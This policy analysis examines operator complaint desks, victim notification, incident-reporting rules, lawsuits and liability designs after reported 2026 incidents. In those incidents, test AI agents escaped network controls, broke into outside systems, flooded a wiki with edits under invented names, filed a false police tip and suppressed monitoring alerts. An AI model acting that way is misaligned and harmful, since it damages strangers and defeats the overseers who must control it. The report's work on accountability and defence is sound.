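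In their busiest week, OpenAI's agents made about 77 edits an hour on DseWiki. At that rate, if the moderator had complained on a Friday and OpenAI had taken three working days to respond, the agents could have made over 9,000 more edits by Wednesday.

An open complaints desk also attracts false complaints. A competitor might invent an attack to stop a company's agents, or someone might pose as a victim to get hold of a transcript. The operator's own log is a good first test. Suppose that 20% of complaints are true, and that the log contains a matching request for 95% of true complaints and 10% of false ones. If there is a match, the chance that the complaint is true is

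(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10) ≈ 70%

Without a match in the proxy log, the probability falls to about 1.4%. At 70%, a short pause is usually justified while someone reads the transcript. But an agent that has escaped its network controls may leave no entry in the log, so staff shouldn't dismiss a complaint about a break-in just because they find no match. They should also check the machine and the transcript.

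Before sharing any evidence, the operator should confirm that the complainant controls the affected site, for example by asking for a reply from an address at its domain. Stopping an agent shouldn't have to wait for this check. If a model sorts the complaints, the operator should treat each one as untrusted text, because it could contain hidden instructions. The model could put urgent cases first, but it shouldn't be able to close a complaint or send out data.

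### Warning people who haven't complained

The operator should warn outsiders whenever they may have something to do, such as replacing a password, fixing a flaw, discarding a tip or cleaning up a page. It needn't write to every website where an agent opened one page too many. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Send a first notice within a day of identifying the victim, even if the investigation isn't finished.
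2. State in the first sentence that the operator's agent caused the harm, and when.
3. List what the agent read, changed or left behind, the addresses it used, and any flaw or password that others could still exploit.
4. Give the name and phone number of someone who can answer questions, and a way to confirm through the operator's website that the notice is genuine.
5. If nobody acknowledges the notice within a working day, telephone. If that fails, try the site's host or a national cyber response team.
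6. Send corrections as the investigation continues, and tell the victim before publishing anything about the case.

The fourth step matters because an unexpected email about a break-in looks much like a scam. The fifth step would have helped on DseWiki, where the site's operator was hard to reach but its host was willing to talk.

An early notice may contain mistakes, and some recipients will spend time on an incident that turns out to be harmless. The operator can reduce these problems by separating what it has confirmed from what it suspects. In the Medicare case, even a two-line warning on August 12 would have given the agency four more weeks to fix the flaw.

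Publishing an incident can make it harder to time the warning to victims. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and the Philadelphia police had only two days before Anthropic's report came out. An operator can offer to delay publication briefly while the victim fixes an open flaw, but a long delay leaves other possible victims uninformed.

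### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

By 2025, OpenAI's information for website owners listed the IP addresses of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages) and of ChatGPT-User, the service that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users. Anthropic gave website owners an email address for reporting malfunctions in its crawler, ClaudeBot, and asked them to write from an email address at the affected domain so that it could verify the report.

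These arrangements help with traffic that arrives under the product's own name. Most of the edits on DseWiki came from rented Azure addresses under names the agents had invented, so a list of crawler addresses wouldn't have identified them. The list could have helped with a smaller part of the traffic, since eSecurity Planet reports that the researchers also found related visits from ChatGPT-User.

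The companies have said more about how they inform the public. After the wiki story broke, OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents, according to Nolan. On September 16, OpenAI published six reports and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing unintended behavior by its models. Anthropic has instead published separate investigations of its incidents since July.

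| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Voluntary framework, with six reports at launch | Separate investigations |
| Fastest known notice | Hugging Face, within about a day of linking the attack to its agents | Two of three hacked organizations, within about a week of finding the intrusions |
| Slow or missing notice | Services Australia, about four weeks after documenting the intrusion; DseWiki's host, none by September 9 | Philadelphia police, probably one to two weeks after finding the tip |

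Anthropic seems to have the better record of notifying those affected once it has found a problem. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it notified everyone affected by its four intrusions. It also notified each government agency in its October report. But both companies chose which cases to publish, so the comparison may change as outsiders find more.

Public reports help researchers and other operators, but the moderator of a small wiki is unlikely to read them. The most useful thing either company could publish for people like that moderator is one address for complaints about any of its agents, including those in tests, with a deadline for pausing an agent that is still doing harm. Each company could then report how many complaints it received and how often it met the deadline.

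## Who should be legally responsible

An operator that ignores a complaint may still face a lawsuit or regulatory action. That risk can give it a reason to pay for controls that mainly protect outsiders, but only if the victim can trace the harm to the operator and the law offers a remedy. Judges and legislators developed most of the relevant law to deal with careless people and deliberate hackers, and an agent that breaks into a system on its own fits neither description well.

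### Negligence and computer misuse

Negligence is the most likely basis for a claim. In the United States, a victim generally has to show that the operator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that courts compensate. A careful operator must have been able to foresee harm of that general kind, but the operator needn't have intended the harm or foreseen the exact attack. Since the disclosures of 2026, an operator has a much weaker argument that nobody expected an agent to break into a stranger's system to finish a test.

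Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. US courts often refuse negligence damages for financial losses that don't stem from injury or property damage. Such losses might include a victim's bill for forensic specialists and the hours DseWiki's operator spent cleaning up.

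Laws against computer misuse cover the cost of investigating a break-in, but they require intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030), punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and take information from it. Some victims can also sue under it, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. An agent isn't a legal person, so a court would have to look at what the operator's staff intended. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack test programs, not Hugging Face. Parts of the statute cover reckless or accidental damage, but only after intentional unauthorized access. The UK's Computer Misuse Act has a similar gap, because the offender must know the access is unauthorized.

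If an operator discovers its agents inside someone else's system and lets them continue, the access starts to look intentional. This gives a careful operator a reason to stop them immediately, but it also discourages a cynical one from checking what its agents are doing.

Executive Order 14409 directs the Department of Justice to prioritize AI-facilitated cybercrime under this statute and two others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order can't remove the intent requirement, so the order mostly affects people who use agents to commit crimes.

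The false tip to the Philadelphia police probably falls outside all of these laws. The form was open to the public, the tip cost the police little, and laws against false reports generally apply to people who know the report is false.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. People can claim against the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence, even if they never bought the product. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury or the destruction of data they don't use professionally. A hobbyist whose files an agent deleted might have a claim, but a company like Hugging Face would not.

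US courts have not settled how far a model provider is responsible for what its customers do. One early order suggests that third parties can at least ask a court to make the provider act. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his ex-girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary, and the alleged harassment was directed by a person, not an autonomous agent. Florida has gone further by suing OpenAI for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, but that case also concerns chatbot conversations rather than agents.

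### Duties to report incidents

A victim can't sue over an intrusion it never learns about, so liability depends partly on reporting duties. The table lists the main ones.

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
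| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 15 days, or less for deaths and damage to critical infrastructure | High-risk duties postponed |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organizations responsible for the personal data in a breach, to their national authority | 72 hours where feasible | In force since 2018 |

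The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 will cover little before then.

Most of the incidents of 2026 would probably fall below the reporting thresholds. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A developer also has to report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary EU code for advanced models also asks for an initial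 report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model is on the market, so it is unclear whether the Act covers experimental models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 early in 2026, and the company rejected the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

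None of the three AI rules in the table requires an operator to warn a stranger whose system its agent entered. Under the GDPR, the duty to give notice usually falls on the victim, if the victim was holding other people's data.

### What the White House announced in October

On October 9, the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, gave Axios a statement that officials described as a mandate. In it, the task force said that AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this process is "not optional". The task force also told Anthropic to be open with the affected organizations and to help them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the full text of the statement.

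The statement cites no law, sets no penalty and doesn't define an incident. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with AI companies, part of an accord that President Trump has called "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The statement is therefore better understood as a political demand than a regulation. Companies still have reason to comply, because Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission and could investigate them.

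The statement came after Anthropic reported to the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Like the police tip, the applications involved no break-in, so a reporting rule limited to intrusions would not have covered them.

The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. National reporting standards were still in preparation on November 12 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

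### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27.

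The state relies on two legal theories. The first is its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can use it without proving how much any third party lost, but the deception claims depend on what OpenAI promised, so a company that had promised nothing about its safeguards would be harder to sue on that basis. The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. OpenAI could reply that the attack mainly harmed one company, which may be why the complaint also mentions public websites, a foreign government's health database and the danger of future attacks.

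The complaint alleges that OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert came first. Either way, the attack was already over when OpenAI found out.

California wants court orders to end the alleged practices and the nuisance, restitution, the surrender of any profits from violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would be

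80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might instead count every misleading statement separately, which could produce a far larger sum. The orders and the surrender of profits could also cost OpenAI much more.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, repeated the accusations in a newsletter on November 22 (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

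A public interest law nonprofit filed a separate suit in California over the same attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, as its Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed them over possible violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

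The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Strangers can't avoid an agent they have never heard of, but it is less clear that a break-in at a technology company injures consumers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind, though it can seek an order and then penalties if the company breaks it.

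### The case for making the cheapest preventer pay

The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Legal liability would shift that cost to a party that can reduce it.

The law professors Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner made the best-known version of this argument in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006). Internet providers were largely immune from liability for the viruses and worms that passed through their networks. Lichtman and Posner argued that a third party should share responsibility when the law can't effectively reach the wrongdoer and the third party is well placed to detect or prevent the harm. Virus writers were often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, while internet providers controlled the connections that infected machines used. Lichtman and Posner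 opposed complete immunity but took no position on whether liability should depend on negligence.

An agent's operator is the obvious first defendant because, unlike the agent, it can often pay damages and be deterred by a lawsuit. The argument for also holding a model provider or host liable is weaker than it was for internet providers. A hypothetical case shows when that argument becomes stronger.

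Suppose a company's agent has a 2% chance each year of breaking into a stranger's system and causing $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $20,000 a year. Four parties could each reduce it.

| Party and control | Yearly cost | Risk removed | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: allowlist and tool boundary | $6,000 | 80% | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Model provider: monitor that blocks tool calls | $4,000, including useful work it blocks | 50% | $10,000 | $6,000 |
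| Cloud host: traffic inspection | $4,000 | 10% | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Outside evaluator: test before launch | $2,000 | 30% | $6,000 | $4,000 |

The evaluator's test prevents the most harm per dollar, but the operator's controls give the largest net benefit. Once the operator's controls are in place, only $4,000 of expected harm remains. If the three parties' measures work independently, adding the provider's monitor would prevent another $2,000 of harm at a cost of $4,000, while adding the evaluator's test would prevent $1,200 at a cost of $2,000. Neither is worth adding because each costs more than the harm it would prevent, so it makes sense to put liability on the operator alone.

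A negligence court could reach the same result with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its cost is less than the expected harm it prevents:

$6,000 < (2% − 0.4%) × $1,000,000 = $16,000

Who should be responsible depends on the cost of the controls and the size of the harm. If the operator is a small company without security staff, its controls might cost $15,000, for a net benefit of only $1,000, and the provider's monitor is then the better choice. If the harm would be $10 million, it is worth combining the operator's controls, the provider's monitor and the evaluator's test, but still not adding the host's inspection.

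Making the operator liable also fails if the operator can't pay for the harm. A company with $200,000 in assets can lose at most that amount, so the controls save it only 1.6% × $200,000 = $3,200 in expected liability, and it won't spend $6,000 on them. A rich operator won't buy them either if victims trace only one intrusion in four, because its expected saving falls from $16,000 to $4,000. In these cases, there is a good argument for making the model provider share the liability. The provider and operator can divide the cost through their contract, while the victim has no contract with either.

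Searching all traffic for a rare intrusion takes a host far more work than disconnecting one machine identified in a well-supported complaint. The law could therefore hold hosts liable for ignoring such complaints without requiring them to inspect all traffic. The same rule would suit model providers that have evidence of harm from a customer's account.

Evaluators that only give advice are a poor target for liability. In the example, the evaluator charges $2,000, and $14,000 of expected harm remains. If it had to cover that harm, it would need to charge $16,000, and many operators would skip the test. But an evaluator that builds or runs the test environment, as Irregular did for Anthropic, can prevent some mistakes directly and should be liable for them, as an operator would be.

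### Arguments against broad liability

A party that pays for harm but doesn't receive the full benefit of useful work will block too much of that work. Suppose a model provider earns $500 a year from a small customer whose agent is worth $20,000 to that customer. If liability adds $1,000 to the provider's expected costs, the provider will close the account unless it can raise the price. Lichtman and Posner accepted that internet providers might turn away customers for the same reason, but they favored designing liability carefully rather than abolishing it.

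Under US copyright law, hosts can avoid liability for their users' violations if they promptly remove material after a valid notice. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of mostly automated notices and found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity. A host that removes everything reported, to be safe, will therefore remove some lawful material. Acting on every complaint about agents would probably lead to similar mistakes.

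Courts can take overblocking into account. According to law professor Robin Feldman, quoted in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, they weigh an alleged defect against how fixing it would affect the product. But a cautious provider may restrict its product long before any court considers the question.

Fixed compliance costs also favor large companies. A $15,000 requirement is 15% of a $100,000 agent budget but only 0.15% of a $10 million one. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* makes a similar point about mandatory government reviews of new models, and suggests that OpenAI's support for them may partly reflect its business interests. However, small operators can harm strangers as badly as large ones, so exempting them completely would leave their victims unprotected. Building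 cheap controls into agent software would be a better way to reduce the burden on small operators.

The most serious objection is that liability punishes disclosure. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own public reports, including its admission that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less, or not to search their transcripts. An operator that cares only about money will report an incident when

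penalty if it reports < chance that someone else finds out × penalty if it hides the incident

If outsiders would discover one hidden incident in ten, the penalty for hiding an incident has to be more than ten times the penalty for reporting it. Even that doesn't help if the operator never looks for incidents, so the law would also need to penalize failing to keep or check records.

In US aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar program for agents could reduce fines for operators that report quickly, while preserving victims' right to compensation. The White House task force has discussed letting critical infrastructure companies report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but that would mainly protect the companies that are attacked, not the operators whose agents attack them.

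Voluntary anti-botnet codes had little visible effect, yet opponents of new duties often prefer voluntary commitments, and the federal approach to AI still relies on them. When the White House presented its industry accord in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

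### Four possible legal designs

The table lists designs that legislators could use to go beyond current law. They are proposals for agents, but other fields already use each of them.

| Design | What the operator has to do | What the stranger gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required controls | Install everything on a fixed list | Prevention, but no automatic compensation | The list goes out of date |
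| Strict liability | Pay for harm even if it was careful | Compensation without having to prove carelessness | Fails if the operator can't pay or nobody traces the harm |
| Safe harbor | Meet a recognized standard | Compensation only from operators that fall short | A weak standard protects weak operators |
| Compulsory insurance | Buy cover for harm to outsiders | A solvent company to claim against | Insurers have little data for setting prices |

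A fixed list of required controls is easiest to check, and some controls belong on almost any list. For example, testing network isolation before a hacking exercise would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's intrusions. Vague requirements are harder to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a US appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a company to maintain a reasonable security program because the order didn't specify what the company had to do. But a list specific enough to enforce can become obsolete within months when models improve quickly, and it can't easily prevent harms such as a false police tip.

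Strict liability leaves the choice of controls to the operator, which usually knows its own agents best. It also gives the operator a reason to consider harm when deciding how many agents to run. Under negligence, a careful operator pays nothing for the harm that remains despite its controls, so it has no reason to consider that harm before doubling its fleet. Under strict liability, the operator in the example would pay for the remaining harm, which is $4,000 a year per agent. Applying strict liability to every unwanted request would bring too many small claims to court, so it makes more sense for intrusions, destroyed data and serious overloads than for a stray email.

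Since 2018, Ohio has had a safe harbor law that gives businesses a defense against some lawsuits over stolen data if their security programs follow a recognized standard. A similar law for AI agents would reward operators for adopting controls and give small operators a clear target. But it would leave victims of a compliant operator without compensation, and the companies that help write the standard would benefit from making it easy to meet. A legislature could limit the damage by letting the safe harbor block fines but not claims for a victim's actual costs.

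Insurance helps when operators can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose 1,000 operators each have a 0.4% yearly chance of causing $1 million in harm. An insurer covering all of them would expect $4 million in claims a year and have to charge each operator at least $4,000. It could encourage prevention by offering discounts for allowlists or monitoring. But many operators use the same few models. If a fault in one model led 200 operators' agents to break into outside systems in the same week, the insurer would face $200 million in claims. It would need a limit on claims, large reserves or government support.

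These designs can be combined. A legislature could require a few checks that are cheap and unlikely to become obsolete, such as testing isolation and keeping records of outside contacts. It could also make operators strictly liable for intrusions, require insurance where agents have dangerous capabilities or unusually broad access, and reduce fines for prompt reporting. Model providers and hosts would be liable when they ignored good evidence of continuing harm. Small nuisances would still need a cheaper remedy than a lawsuit. A fixed payment of, say, $100 per hour of cleanup, claimed through the operator's complaints desk, would partly compensate a volunteer who runs a wiki for the time spent deleting an agent's edits.
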